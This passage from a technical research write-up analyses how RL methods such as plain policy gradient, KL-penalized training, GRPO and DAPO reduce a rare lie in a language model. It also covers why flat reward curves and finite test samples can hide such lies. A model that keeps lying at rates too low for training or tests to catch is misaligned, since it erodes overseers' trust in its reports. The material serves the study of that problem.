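The construction is a chain of key situations in which the policy learns later ones only after earlier ones. Each situation takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed for the one two places before it. If an early situation takes a million updates, the one two places later takes at least about a billion, and the one two places after that takes at least about 30 trillion. Li and colleagues conclude that the constant 1/c in Mei and colleagues' upper bound can become prohibitively large.

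This is a worst-case result. Li and colleagues chose the task to be hard and omit the constants' values, so the formula can't be used to estimate the length of an actual training run. It also doesn't imply that removing a rare lie takes exponential time. A policy that answers a single question and lies once in 10,000 attempts has a shortfall of 0.0001, already far below 0.07. It produces the best output on nearly every attempt, so the 1/t law is the relevant result.

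### Natural policy gradient

Training removes a rare lie slowly because it follows the plain gradient in the logits, not because the objective requires it. Natural policy gradient optimizes the same objective but rescales the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in each parameter alters the policy's probabilities. It therefore takes larger steps in directions where changing the logits barely alters the distribution.

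The calculation is short when there are two answers. Let x be the honest answer's logit minus the lie's. A small increase in x raises the average reward by p(1 − p)Δ times that increase. The Fisher information about x is p(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second leaves Δ, so every update raises x by ηΔ, whatever the value of p. The odds of lying, p/(1 − p), follow

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\;e^{-\eta\Delta}$$

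With ηΔ = 1, each tenfold drop in p takes ln 10, or about 2.3, updates once p is small. Going from 1% to 0.01% therefore takes about 4.6 updates, compared with about 4,950 for the plain gradient.

With more than two outputs, natural policy gradient adds η times the advantage to each logit, while Hedge adds η times the reward. Both produce the same policy, because the advantage and the reward differ by the same amount for every output. Liu and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient also converges exponentially in multi-step tasks, again with exact gradients and any constant learning rate. Known upper bounds on the number of steps it needs don't grow with the number of situations, unlike the time ordinary policy gradient takes on the task of Li and colleagues.

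Like Hedge, though, natural policy gradient requires the lie's reward at every update. If rewards come only from sampled answers, only a fraction p of samples reveal the lie's reward, so each sampled lie has to be weighted by 1/p to make the average correct. At p = 0.01%, one sampled lie would lower its own logit by about 10,000ηΔ, while a sampled honest answer would raise the honest logit by only about 0.0001ηΔ. Avoiding such jumps requires a much lower learning rate, which loses most of the speed. The adaptive learning rate of Liu and colleagues has the same problem, since it also grows as the lie becomes rarer.

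### The floor left by entropy and KL penalties

Trainers often add a second term to the reward to keep the policy from changing too much or becoming too predictable. The added term changes both the policy that training converges to and how fast it converges.

One such term is an entropy bonus, which adds τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, to the objective. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, the policy then approaches its optimum exponentially. However, the bonus changes the optimum to the softmax of the rewards divided by τ, which gives every output a positive probability. With one honest answer, one lie, Δ = 1 and τ = 0.2, the odds of lying at the optimum are e⁻⁵, so the policy lies about 0.67% of the time.

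For language models, a KL penalty is more common. It charges the policy λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, a measure of how far the two distributions differ. The reference is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. At the optimum of the penalized objective, no shift of probability between the two answers can pay off, so the quantity

$$r(a)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

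must be the same for the honest answer and the lie. Setting the two values equal and rearranging gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\;e^{-\Delta/\lambda}$$

The odds of lying converge to the reference model's odds times e^(−Δ/λ). Suppose the reference model lies 1% of the time, the reward gap Δ is 1 and λ is 0.2. The reference odds are 1/99 and e⁻⁵ is about 0.0067, so the trained policy lies about 0.007% of the time, or about once in 14,700 answers. More training can't lower this rate. If the policy fell below it, the penalty would push the probability of lying back up.

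The floor depends on the ratio of the reward gap to λ, so lies that lose less reward remain much more common. With λ still at 0.2, a lie that loses only half a point of reward ends at about 0.08%, twelve times the rate for a lie that loses a full point. The reference model's lie rate matters less, because halving it only roughly halves the floor.

The penalty also affects the speed. For the two-answer case, differentiating the penalized objective gives the change in x, the difference between the logits, per update:

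$$\dot x=2\eta\,p(1-p)\,\big[\Delta-\lambda\,(x-x_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The factor p(1 − p) remains. The bracket starts at Δ if training begins from the reference model, and reaches zero at the floor. Near the floor, where p is close to its final value, each update shrinks the remaining distance in x by a fraction 2ηλp(1 − p). Convergence is exponential, but the exponent contains the probability of the lie. The rate in Mei and colleagues' theorem for the entropy bonus likewise contains a lower bound on the probability of the least likely output.

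The following table uses a reference model that lies 1% of the time, with η = Δ = 1.

| KL coefficient λ | Lie probability at the floor | About one lie in | Updates to halve the distance in x, near the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 270 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 730 | 510 |
| 0.2 | 0.0068% | 14,700 | 25,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.000046% | 2.2 million | 7.6 million |

Convergence is quick only when the final policy still lies fairly often. At λ = 0.2, reducing p from 1% to 0.01% takes about 27,000 updates, more than five times as many as without a penalty. By the time p reaches 0.01%, the penalty cancels about 92% of the reward gap. Exponential convergence is eventually faster than 1/t convergence, but here it is convergence to a policy that still lies.

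Mei and colleagues consider two ways of removing the bias from an entropy bonus. The trainer can use the bonus for a while and then switch it off, which removes the bound's dependence on a bad starting point. This helps training find a rare good output, but the 1/t law applies again once the bonus is off. Alternatively, the trainer can shrink τ gradually, in proportion to 1/ln t. The floor that the policy approaches then keeps falling. They conjecture that this can be faster than 1/t, and their simulations support this, but they have no complete proof. Their version also multiplies all the logits by a number slightly above one at each update. That makes unlikely outputs rarer whether or not they are bad, so it helps against a rare lie only if the policy already favors honesty.

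### The flat reward curve

Trainers normally follow a run by plotting average reward against the number of updates. In the two-answer example without a penalty, this curve is pΔ below its maximum. The 4,500 updates that reduce lying from 0.1% to 0.01% raise the average reward by 0.0009, or about two ten-millionths per update. In practice, rewards also depend on much besides honesty. If differences in answer quality give individual rewards a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 1,000 answers fluctuates by about 0.0095, nearly a hundred times the shortfall that remains when lying is at 0.01%.

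The long-run reward shortfall doesn't depend on Δ, the reward lost by lying. Since p is about 1/(2ηΔt), the shortfall pΔ is about 1/(2ηt). Suppose lying lowers the reward by 1 point on one prompt and by 0.1 points on another. After 5,000 updates with η = 1 on each, both shortfalls are about 0.0001, but the lie probability is about 0.01% on the first prompt and 0.1% on the second. Two reward curves can therefore look equally flat even when the lie rates differ by a factor of ten.

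The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues proposes diminishing returns as evidence that training has converged. The strength of that evidence depends on the law of convergence. Under natural policy gradient with ηΔ = 1 and exact gradients, the reward still to be gained is about 0.6 times the gain from the last update, so the remainder becomes negligible when the gains do. Under the 1/t law, the remainder is the latest gain multiplied by the number of updates so far. After 5,000 updates, the gain per update is 0.00000002 and the remainder is 5,000 times larger. A reward curve that has looked flat for a long time may therefore have more left to gain than its slope suggests.

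For many purposes this is harmless. If a developer can tolerate one lie in a thousand and each lie lowers reward by a full point, the rate equation with η = 1 gives only about 500 updates. The shortfall is then 0.001, and a developer who could measure it that precisely could also bound the lie rate, because p equals the shortfall divided by Δ. The argument is weaker when the tolerable rate is much lower, or when some lies lower reward so little that a small shortfall allows many of them.

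Diminishing returns also appear on the lower plateau, where a policy almost always lies and has yet to discover honesty. For that case, Buhl and colleagues call for a separate safeguard, exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model is not forgoing high reward from strategies it hasn't tried. They suggest, among other methods, drawing many answers from a trusted model and using the best ones to estimate how much reward more exploration could bring. This test could reveal a policy stuck on the lower plateau, which is missing nearly a full point of reward, but it would reveal little about a policy that lies once in 10,000 answers and is missing only 0.0001 of a point.

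Even under the 1/t law, the continued training that Buhl and colleagues plan for deployment gives some protection against drift. Suppose changes in the questions raise the lie probability p by one in a million per update. With η = Δ = 1, training lowers it by 2p² per update, so the two effects cancel at p ≈ 0.07%. Drift would not push the probability above that level, but a policy that entered deployment at 0.01% would gradually climb to it.

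## What a finite batch never sees

The convergence rates so far assume that every update equals the expected update. In practice, training computes each update from a batch of sampled outputs, and a batch contains a whole number of lies. At p = 0.01%, the expected update spreads the effect of one lie evenly over 10,000 outputs, but in actual training the whole effect comes in the batch that contains the lie.

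### How many batches contain no lie

If the policy lies independently with probability p on each of N outputs, the chance that none of them is a lie is

$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-Np}$$

Suppose a batch has 512 prompts with 8 outputs each, so N = 4,096, and p is the same for every prompt and stays fixed during training.

| Lie probability p | Average lies per batch | Batches with no lie | Average lies in 1,000 batches | Chance of no lie in 1,000 batches |
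|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | almost none | 41,000 | almost zero |
| 0.1% | 4.1 | 1.7% | 4,100 | almost zero |
| 0.01% | 0.41 | 66% | 410 | almost zero |
| One in a million | 0.0041 | 99.6% | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| One in ten million | 0.00041 | 99.96% | 0.41 | 66% |

If a model lies in one of every ten million responses, a training run of 1,000 batches probably contains no lie. In a run without one, the size of the penalty for lying makes no difference, because the grader never applies it.

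The same formula gives an upper bound on p when a sample contains no lies. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 gives Np ≈ 3. If p were above 3/N, a sample of N outputs would contain at least one lie at least 95% of the time, so finding none bounds p at about 3/N with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. One batch of 4,096 outputs with no lies gives a bound of 0.073%, and a run of 1,000 such batches gives a bound of about one in 1.4 million. The rule assumes that the grader recognizes every lie. Because the policy changes during training, the bound from a whole run applies to the average of p over the run, which may differ from its final value.

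A model can produce far more outputs in deployment than in training. Suppose it answers 100 million questions a day. If its probability of lying equals the bound from the clean run, it lies about 73 times a day. If the probability is one in ten million, it still lies ten times a day, although training most likely never produced a lie. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) make the same point about testing in *PosteriorBench*: people use a released model more often and on more varied inputs than its testers did, so a behavior too rare to appear in tests can still occur.

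### The same number of lies for every tenfold drop

With one output per update, a sampled lie widens the gap between the honest logit and the lie's by about 2ηΔ, however rare the lie is. A tenfold cut in p requires the gap to grow by ln 10, so the number of sampled lies it takes is

$$\frac{\ln 10}{2\eta\Delta}\approx\frac{1.15}{\eta\Delta}$$

The lie probability does not appear in this formula. With η = 0.01 and Δ = 1, it takes about 115 sampled lies to reduce that probability from 1% to 0.1%, and another 115 to reduce it from 0.1% to 0.01%. But the policy has to produce ten times as many outputs to supply the second 115.

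When the trainer averages the update over a batch of N outputs, each lie counts 1/N as much, so N times as many lies are required. The next table uses batches of 4,096 answers to the single prompt of the running example, with η = Δ = 1.

| Fall in lie probability | Sampled lies | Updates | Outputs sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 4,700 | 450 | 1.8 million |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 4,700 | 4,500 | 18 million |
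| 0.01% to 0.001% | 4,700 | 45,000 | 180 million |

The update counts are the ones that the exact gradient gives. A batch twice as large would leave them unchanged at the same learning rate and double the sampling. It would, however, make each update more predictable. The number of lies in a batch has a mean of Np and a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)), so the signal-to-noise ratio of the push on the lie's logit is

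$$\frac{Np}{\sqrt{Np(1-p)}}\approx\sqrt{Np}$$

For N = 4,096, the ratio is 6.4 at p = 1%, 0.64 at 0.01% and 0.02 at one in ten million. Each tenfold drop in p requires a batch ten times as large to keep the same ratio. In the two-answer case, honest answers add almost no noise because their effect on both logits contains another factor of p.

Every sampled lie pushes its own logit down, so a ratio below 1 is a weaker sign here than usual that an update may point the wrong way. At a lie rate of 0.01%, two batches in three contain no lie, and a batch with exactly one lie moves the logits about 2.4 times as far as the expected update.

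### A theorem for sampled updates

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) argued in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that a tabular policy trained on single samples also converges at the 1/t rate if the learning rate is constant and small. Earlier proofs needed a learning rate that shrinks over time to keep sampling noise from overwhelming progress. Mei and colleagues showed that the noise shrinks by itself as the policy approaches a single output. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) later found a small gap in the argument for the rate, and proved a sharper result for two outputs, in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*

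In their theorem, the policy starts with equal probabilities, draws one answer per update and uses no baseline. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may be random, and the average rewards of the two answers differ by Δ, which is less than 1. The regret R_T is the total reward that the policy is expected to lose over T draws, compared with always giving the better answer. If ηC < Δ, where C is a number that depends on η and is at most e^(2η), then

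$$R_T\le\frac{\ln(1+4\eta\Delta T)}{2\eta}+\frac{\Delta}{2\eta(\Delta-\eta C)}$$

If the worse answer is the lie, each lie earns Δ less reward on average, so dividing the bound by Δ limits the expected number of lies. With Δ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, that number is at most about 135 in a million draws and 158 in ten million. Each further tenfold increase in draws adds at most about 23 lies, which is ln 10/(2ηΔ), the constant number of lies needed to reduce p tenfold.

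Raising the learning rate η makes rare samples count for more and reduces that regret in inverse proportion, but the theorem guarantees this only for learning rates below roughly Δ. For higher rates, Baudry and colleagues construct a problem in which the regret grows as a power of T. They also ran 10,000 simulations of 20,000 draws each, with rewards of 1 or −1 that averaged 0.1 for one answer and 0 for the other. With a learning rate of 0.05, 0.06% of the runs lost more reward than a policy that picks at random. The share rose to 0.5% at a learning rate of 0.1, 3.6% at 0.2 and 15.5% at 0.5. In a failed run, the better answer typically earns a few unlucky rewards early, becomes rare, and then appears too seldom to recover.

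For more than two outputs, the known guarantees cover only tiny learning rates. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) proves that with k outputs, n draws and learning rate η, the regret is at most proportional to k ln(k) ln(n)/η. The bound holds only if η is no higher than the square of the smallest reward gap, divided by 120 times the largest gap and by ln(nk). For 100 outputs, a million draws and gaps between 0.1 and 1, this limit is about 0.0000045. Lattimore calls the requirement disappointing and doubts that the square can be removed.

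### What happens to a lie outside the batch

Trainers often sample several outputs for each prompt and use the group's average reward as the baseline. If all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the policy. With groups of 8 and p = 0.01%, about one group in 1,250 contains a lie. If every honest answer scores 1, the other 1,249 groups have no effect.

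*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which the rare behavior is the one worth learning. Small models have to open chests, and the rare winning strategy is to switch to a hammer. A group of attempts pushes the model toward the hammer only if at least one of them uses it and wins. Adding up the chance of this over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, which predicts how likely the run is to learn the strategy. The researchers changed the training recipe in twelve ways, over 910 runs. With a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups. Model size, from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, made no detectable difference.

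The corresponding count for a lie is the number of groups that contain one. In 1,000 batches of 512 groups, it is about 410 when p is 0.01% and 0.41 when p is one in ten million. After the first find, a strategy that earns a high reward becomes more common, so later groups find it more often and learning speeds up, whereas a penalized lie becomes rarer and later groups find it less often.

Honest answers usually differ in quality, so many groups without a lie still produce an update. Li's rules give its effect on the missing lie. A sampled output with advantage A changes the logit of every other output a by −ηπ(a)A, so the logit of an output missing from the group changes by −ηπ(a) times the sum of the group's advantages. With the group average as the baseline, this sum is zero, and the logits of all the missing outputs do not change. Normalization can still change their probabilities, but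 it multiplies all of them by the same factor. If a lie and an unusual honest wording are equally likely before the update, and the group contains neither, they are equally likely afterward.

*F-GRPO* (2026) analyzes this effect for rare correct answers. A group with both successes and failures changes the policy even if it contains no example of a rare correct approach, and the update can then move probability away from that approach. Suppose the policy solves a problem 90% of the time and uses the rare approach in 0.1% of its answers. The chance that a group produces an update without containing the rare approach rises from 18% for groups of 2 to 57% for groups of 8 and 94% for groups of 32, then falls to 37% for groups of 1,000. The chance is low for very small groups because their answers usually all get the same reward, and it falls for very large groups because they usually include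 the rare approach.

Without a baseline, the logits of the missing outputs fall, because every honest sample lowers them in proportion to their probabilities. If honest answers earn 1 and lies 0, the logit of an output with a probability of 0.01% falls by 0.0001η per draw, or about η over the 10,000 draws that the policy takes, on average, to produce it. Drawing the output then raises its logit by about η if it is an honest wording, but leaves the logit unchanged if it is a lie. Until one of them is drawn, the logits of a lie and an equally rare honest wording therefore fall at the same rate.

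A poor baseline can reverse the drift. Suppose the trainer's baseline is a moving average of rewards, which stands at 0.95 after easier prompts, and honest answers to the current prompt earn 0.9. Every sampled honest answer then has a negative advantage and loses probability, while outputs missing from the batch, including any lies, gain probability.

The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* gives an example in which the word "wedding" earns a reward of 1, "party" earns 0.5, and the baseline always equals the latest reward. Drawing "party" lowers the baseline, so the next "wedding" counts as better than expected, and its logit can rise without limit. Four draws take its probability from 50% to 88%. Commenters blamed the way the example estimates its baseline, or poor exploration in general. The example also overstates the speed, since it adds the whole advantage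 to the sampled word's logit. REINFORCE multiplies the advantage by one minus the word's probability, so the logit of a word at 99.99% would rise only a ten-thousandth as much.

### Does loss of diversity remove rare lies?

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs less varied. If training concentrates probability on a few favored answers, one might expect rare lies to disappear along with other unusual outputs.

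There is good evidence that training reduces the variety of answers. *F-GRPO* cites a 2025 finding that groups of moderate size improve accuracy on the first attempt but narrow the range of answers, and its own analysis proposes a mechanism. In theory, the most likely of several equally good answers gradually takes over, as Mei and colleagues also note in their 2023 paper.

Such narrowing can reduce lying even if the trainer never samples a lie. Suppose a policy has 100 honest wordings, each with a probability of about 1%, and one lie with a probability of 0.01%. Training then raises one wording to 99%, leaving the other 99 with about 0.01% each. If the lie is still a hundredth as likely as each of these, its probability has fallen to about one in a million.

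The 99 other true wordings also became a hundred times rarer, though, so the reduction has nothing to do with honesty. If the policy starts out favoring a false answer on some prompt, and the grader scores it as highly as a true one, the same process makes the false answer dominant.

This process also has a limit. Mei and colleagues show that sampled updates prevent the probability of any output from shrinking faster than 1/t. They also show that the size of a typical update shrinks with the combined probability of everything except the most likely output, so a policy that almost always produces one wording barely changes. Lattimore proves a related bound for rewards between 0 and 1 and logits that start at zero. Over n draws, the logit of any given output stays above −ln(n/δ) with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Increasing n tenfold lowers this bound by only about 2.3.

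Measurements of diversity reveal little about outputs this rare. Entropy, the usual measure, is about 4.6 for 100 equally likely wordings, and a lie with a probability of 0.01% adds about 0.001 to it. Counting the distinct solutions in a few hundred samples would most likely miss the lie. A loss of diversity therefore shows that moderately common alternatives have become rarer, but not whether a particular lie went from one in ten thousand to one in a million or did not change. Developers also treat the loss as a fault to correct, so it is a poor basis for a safety argument.

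### Measuring behavior too rare for ordinary tests

Estimating the probability of a lie takes many more samples than finding one lie. If a model lies with probability p, counting the lies in N outputs estimates p with a relative standard error of about 1/√(Np), which is the inverse of the update's signal-to-noise ratio. Reducing that error to 5% takes about 400/p outputs, which is 4 million when p is 0.01% and 4 billion when p is one in ten million.

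Xun and colleagues did such a count on a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They drew 50 million short responses to each of 20 user prompts and searched them automatically for seven behaviors, such as profanity or a mention of goblins. A behavior with a probability of one in 100,000 appears about 500 times in 50 million responses, which is enough to estimate its probability with an error below 5%. They used these data to build a benchmark of 21 tasks, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and about one in ten.

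The benchmark tests whether methods that use less compute can produce realistic examples of a rare behavior. Each method builds a modified sampler that must show the behavior in at least 10% of its outputs, which for the rarest tasks means raising the behavior's probability ten-thousandfold. The examples should also follow the same distribution as the original model's rare examples, and Xun and colleagues measure the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A close match makes it possible to estimate the behavior's original probability by importance sampling, which weights each example by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the modified sampler.

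No method was faithful while using few inferences, where one inference is roughly one response generated or scored. Adding a system prompt takes few inferences, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples caught up after about a million inferences and kept improving, but finding each example first takes 1/p responses on average. Several more elaborate training methods did no better, and on the rarest tasks they often failed because they found too few examples to learn from. In one task, the model swears in 0.0056% of its responses when explaining the phrase "get sandbagged". The best prompting method ended with a divergence of about 25 after 19,000 inferences, while fine-tuning reached 3 to 4 after 3.7 million.

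Much smaller budgets can suffice when a behavior has degrees of severity. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive responses. They proceed in stages:

1. A smaller model's vocabulary supplies 1,000 random prompts, each 40 tokens long, and the target model responds to all of them.
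2. The researchers keep the 100 prompts with the most severe responses, for example the longest.
3. They try 900 variations of these prompts and reject any whose response falls below the severity of the weakest of the 100.
4. They repeat the last two steps until enough responses reach the target severity. Each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth, and the share of the final set that reaches the target supplies the last factor.

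At its high reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an estimated 0.034% chance of generating at least 20,000 tokens. The estimate took 3,700 evaluations, while the same number of independent prompts would have produced only about one such response. For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 1.3%, after 1,900 evaluations. Eshra and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling in four configurations and found that the averages agreed, but they do not claim accuracy for much rarer events. The estimates also depend heavily on the artificial prompts. Switching to another model's vocabulary changed some of them by up to a factor of a hundred, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

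The staged method is hard to apply to lies. Response length rises gradually toward its target, so intermediate lengths can guide the search, whereas a report usually either contains a given false claim or does not. For this reason, Xun and colleagues give their methods only yes-or-no labels. The two studies also measure different kinds of rarity. Eshra and colleagues vary the prompt and, for the open models, always take the most likely next token, so their probabilities describe how rare the triggering inputs are. A lie that appears once in ten thousand answers to the same prompt is closer to the tasks in *PosteriorBench*, where the most faithful method still needed millions of inferences.

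## How group normalization, clipping and adaptive optimizers change the scaling

The rates derived so far apply to the plain policy gradient, where the advantage is the reward minus an average. Many current methods for training language models also divide that difference by the standard deviation of rewards among answers to the same prompt. When lies are rare, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it increases the penalty for each lie. How much this helps depends on how many answers the trainer samples per prompt.

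### Dividing by the group's spread

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the mean reward of a prompt's G outputs from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of output i receives this advantage. Suppose a group of eight contains seven honest answers, each with a reward of 1, and one lie with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. Each honest answer gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the lie gets about −2.65. Without dividing by the standard deviation, these would be +0.125 and −0.875.

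Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the size of the reward gap. If the lie earned 0.9 instead of 0, the rewards' differences from the mean and the standard deviation would all shrink to a tenth, so the advantages would stay the same. If only honesty affects the reward, GRPO therefore removes the slowdown that a small reward gap causes under the plain policy gradient.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, for pass/fail rewards, the update for one prompt is the difference between two average directions, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The difference is the average direction that favors the group's passing answers minus the average direction that favors its failing ones. In the two-answer example, a group of G answers with k lies therefore pushes the lie's logit down by √(k(G − k))/G.

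### The arcsine objective

Let s = 1 − p be the success rate, here the chance of an honest answer. The plain expected update follows the gradient of s. In a very large group, the standard deviation is close to √(s(1 − s)), so GRPO follows

$$\frac{\nabla s}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{s}\big)$$

The equality holds because 1/√(s(1 − s)) is the derivative of 2 arcsin √s. Davis and Recht (2025) conclude in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that GRPO in effect maximizes this transform of the success rate. The transform is steep near s = 0 and s = 1, so raising the success rate from 99.9% to 100% covers a thousandth of the range of s but about a fiftieth of the transform's range.

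The push on the lie's logit becomes p(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), which is about √p for a rare lie. At p = 0.01% it is 0.01 instead of 0.0001. Converting logits to probabilities still multiplies by p, so p falls at the rate 2ηp^(3/2), and the solution is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(t)}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_0}}+\eta t$$

The lie probability p now falls as 1/t² instead of 1/t. With η = 1, going from 1% to 0.1% takes about 22 updates, because 1/√p has to rise from 10 to 31.6. Going from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 68 updates, compared with 4,500 under the plain gradient.

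Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the success rate, because a sufficiently flexible model that reaches the global maximum answers every question correctly under either objective. But they allow that the choice may affect the path of training, and the difficulty of training away a rare lie comes entirely from that path. They also mention a more aggressive option, dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation. In large groups this maximizes the log-odds of success, and the push on the lie's logit then does not depend on p, as with natural policy gradient.

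### Where the square root stops

All this assumes a group large enough to estimate the standard deviation accurately. At p = 0.01%, the true standard deviation is 0.01, but the value measured in a group of eight is zero if the group contains no lie and at least 0.33 if it contains one. Dividing by the measured value therefore triples the penalty for a sampled lie, whereas dividing by the true value would multiply it by 100. A group with no lie has no effect. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that estimates taken only from groups with both passing and failing answers are biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

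Bay and Yearick give the expected push exactly, as a sum over the possible numbers of lies in a group:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom{G}{k}p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\sqrt{k(G-k)}$$

When Gp is far below 1, almost every group that contains a lie contains exactly one. Such a group occurs with probability Gp and pushes the lie's logit down by √(G − 1)/G, so the average push is p√(G − 1), which is again linear in p. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent statement, that the push never exceeds this value and approaches it as p goes to zero.

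Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives an average push of p(G − 1)/G. Dividing multiplies that push by G/√(G − 1), however rare the lie becomes. This factor is 3.0 for groups of 8, 4.1 for groups of 16 and 32 for groups of 1,024.

| Fall in lie probability (η = 1) | Updates, plain gradient | Updates, GRPO with very large groups | Updates, GRPO with G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
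| 1% to 0.1% | 450 | 22 | 170 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 4,500 | 68 | 1,700 |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 45,000 | 216 | 17,000 |

With groups of eight, each tenfold drop in the frequency of lies takes ten times as many updates as the one before, as it does under the plain gradient. The square-root law applies only when lies make up more than roughly 1/G of samples, where G is the group size. For groups of eight, that is about 12%.

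Very large groups would restore it, but they use many more outputs. Bay and Yearick estimate that coming within a fraction ε of the large-group push takes a group size of 1/(8εp(1 − p)), and warn that this estimate is too low when p is near 0 or 1. For 90% of the push at p = 0.01%, their exact sum gives a group size of about 20,000 answers to the same prompt. At that size, the 68 updates in the table use about 1.4 million outputs, whereas 1,700 updates with groups of eight use about 14,000. At the same learning rate, the small groups use fewer outputs because they take a few large steps, each triggered by a single lie, which also makes their progress erratic.

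For any fixed group size and fixed weights, the push on a sufficiently rare lie shrinks at least as fast as its probability p. Davis and Recht consider every scheme in which an answer's weight depends on whether it passes and on how many others in its group pass. By their formula, the expected push on the lie is p(1 − p) times a polynomial in p. As p goes to zero, this polynomial approaches a constant, the weight of an honest answer in an all-honest group minus the weight of a lone lie. For GRPO the constant is 0 − (−√(G − 1)) = √(G − 1), where G is the group size. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives a lone lie a weight of −G, so the push becomes approximately Gp, which is larger but still proportional to p.

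### Dr. GRPO, leave-one-out and DAPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, regard dividing by the standard deviation as a flaw because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always passes or almost always fails. They call this a difficulty bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the mean but doesn't divide. When a lie is rare, the division is the only reason GRPO pushes against it harder than the plain gradient does, so Dr. GRPO loses that benefit.

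They also drop GRPO's division of each output's loss by its length. That division gives each token of a wrong 2,000-token answer a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 200-token answer, so training only weakly penalizes the tokens of a lie inside a long report.

The leave-one-out method (RLOO) compares each reward with the mean of the other G − 1 rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that RLOO's advantages equal Dr. GRPO's multiplied by G/(G − 1), a factor that adjusting the learning rate can offset. With this baseline, the expected push is exactly p(1 − p).

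*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the division but adds "dynamic sampling", which discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong and draws more prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. The next table applies the four methods to the running example, with one group of eight per update, η = 1 and p = 0.01%.

| Method | Advantage of a lone lie | Expected push on the lie's logit | Outputs drawn per update | Updates from 0.1% to 0.01% |
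|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | −0.875 | 0.0000875 | 8 | 5,100 |
| Leave-one-out | −1 | 0.0001 | 8 | 4,500 |
| GRPO | −2.65 | 0.00026 | 8 | 1,700 |
| DAPO | −2.65 | 0.33 | 10,000 | 3 or 4 |

Under DAPO, the push per update doesn't shrink as p falls, because the trainer keeps sampling until a lie appears. DAPO and GRPO push equally hard per sampled output. GRPO makes the same corrections, but only in one of every 1,250 updates, and the groups in the other 1,249 change nothing.

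Refilling the batch helps less when there are many prompts. Okonkwo and colleagues prove that discarding uniform groups only rescales the objective, so every prompt's contribution grows by the same factor. Suppose half the prompts elicit the lie with probability 0.01% and the other half always produce mixed groups. A batch of 512 retained groups then contains 0.4 lies on average, compared with 0.2 in an unfiltered batch. Once the policy has nearly mastered the other prompts and they produce mixed groups only one time in ten, the average rises to about 4, but the trainer has to draw about 10,000 groups to fill the batch.

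Several other variants deliberately give more weight to hard problems, which weakens the push against a rare failure. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares about two dozen weightings. One of them, F-GRPO, multiplies GRPO's advantage by a power of the prompt's failure rate. With an exponent of 1, a single lie in a group of eight receives only an eighth of the penalty it would get under GRPO.

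Decugis and colleagues also tried multiplying every penalty for failure by a constant. This would remove a lie faster by a constant factor but wouldn't change the scaling. In their runs on programming problems, reward rose quickly at first but later declined, and the change in the model's output weights stayed concentrated in a single direction.

### Experiments on nearly solved prompts

None of these papers measures how a rare failure declines on a prompt that a language model almost always gets right. The closest is a small experiment in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues ran GRPO on eight problems from the MATH dataset, with eight responses per problem in each cycle. Once the model solved all eight consistently, the policy loss fell to zero and progress stalled. They count this as a collapse because they had hoped that further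 training would shorten the answers. The experiment is a weak check on rare errors because 64 correct answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.7%.

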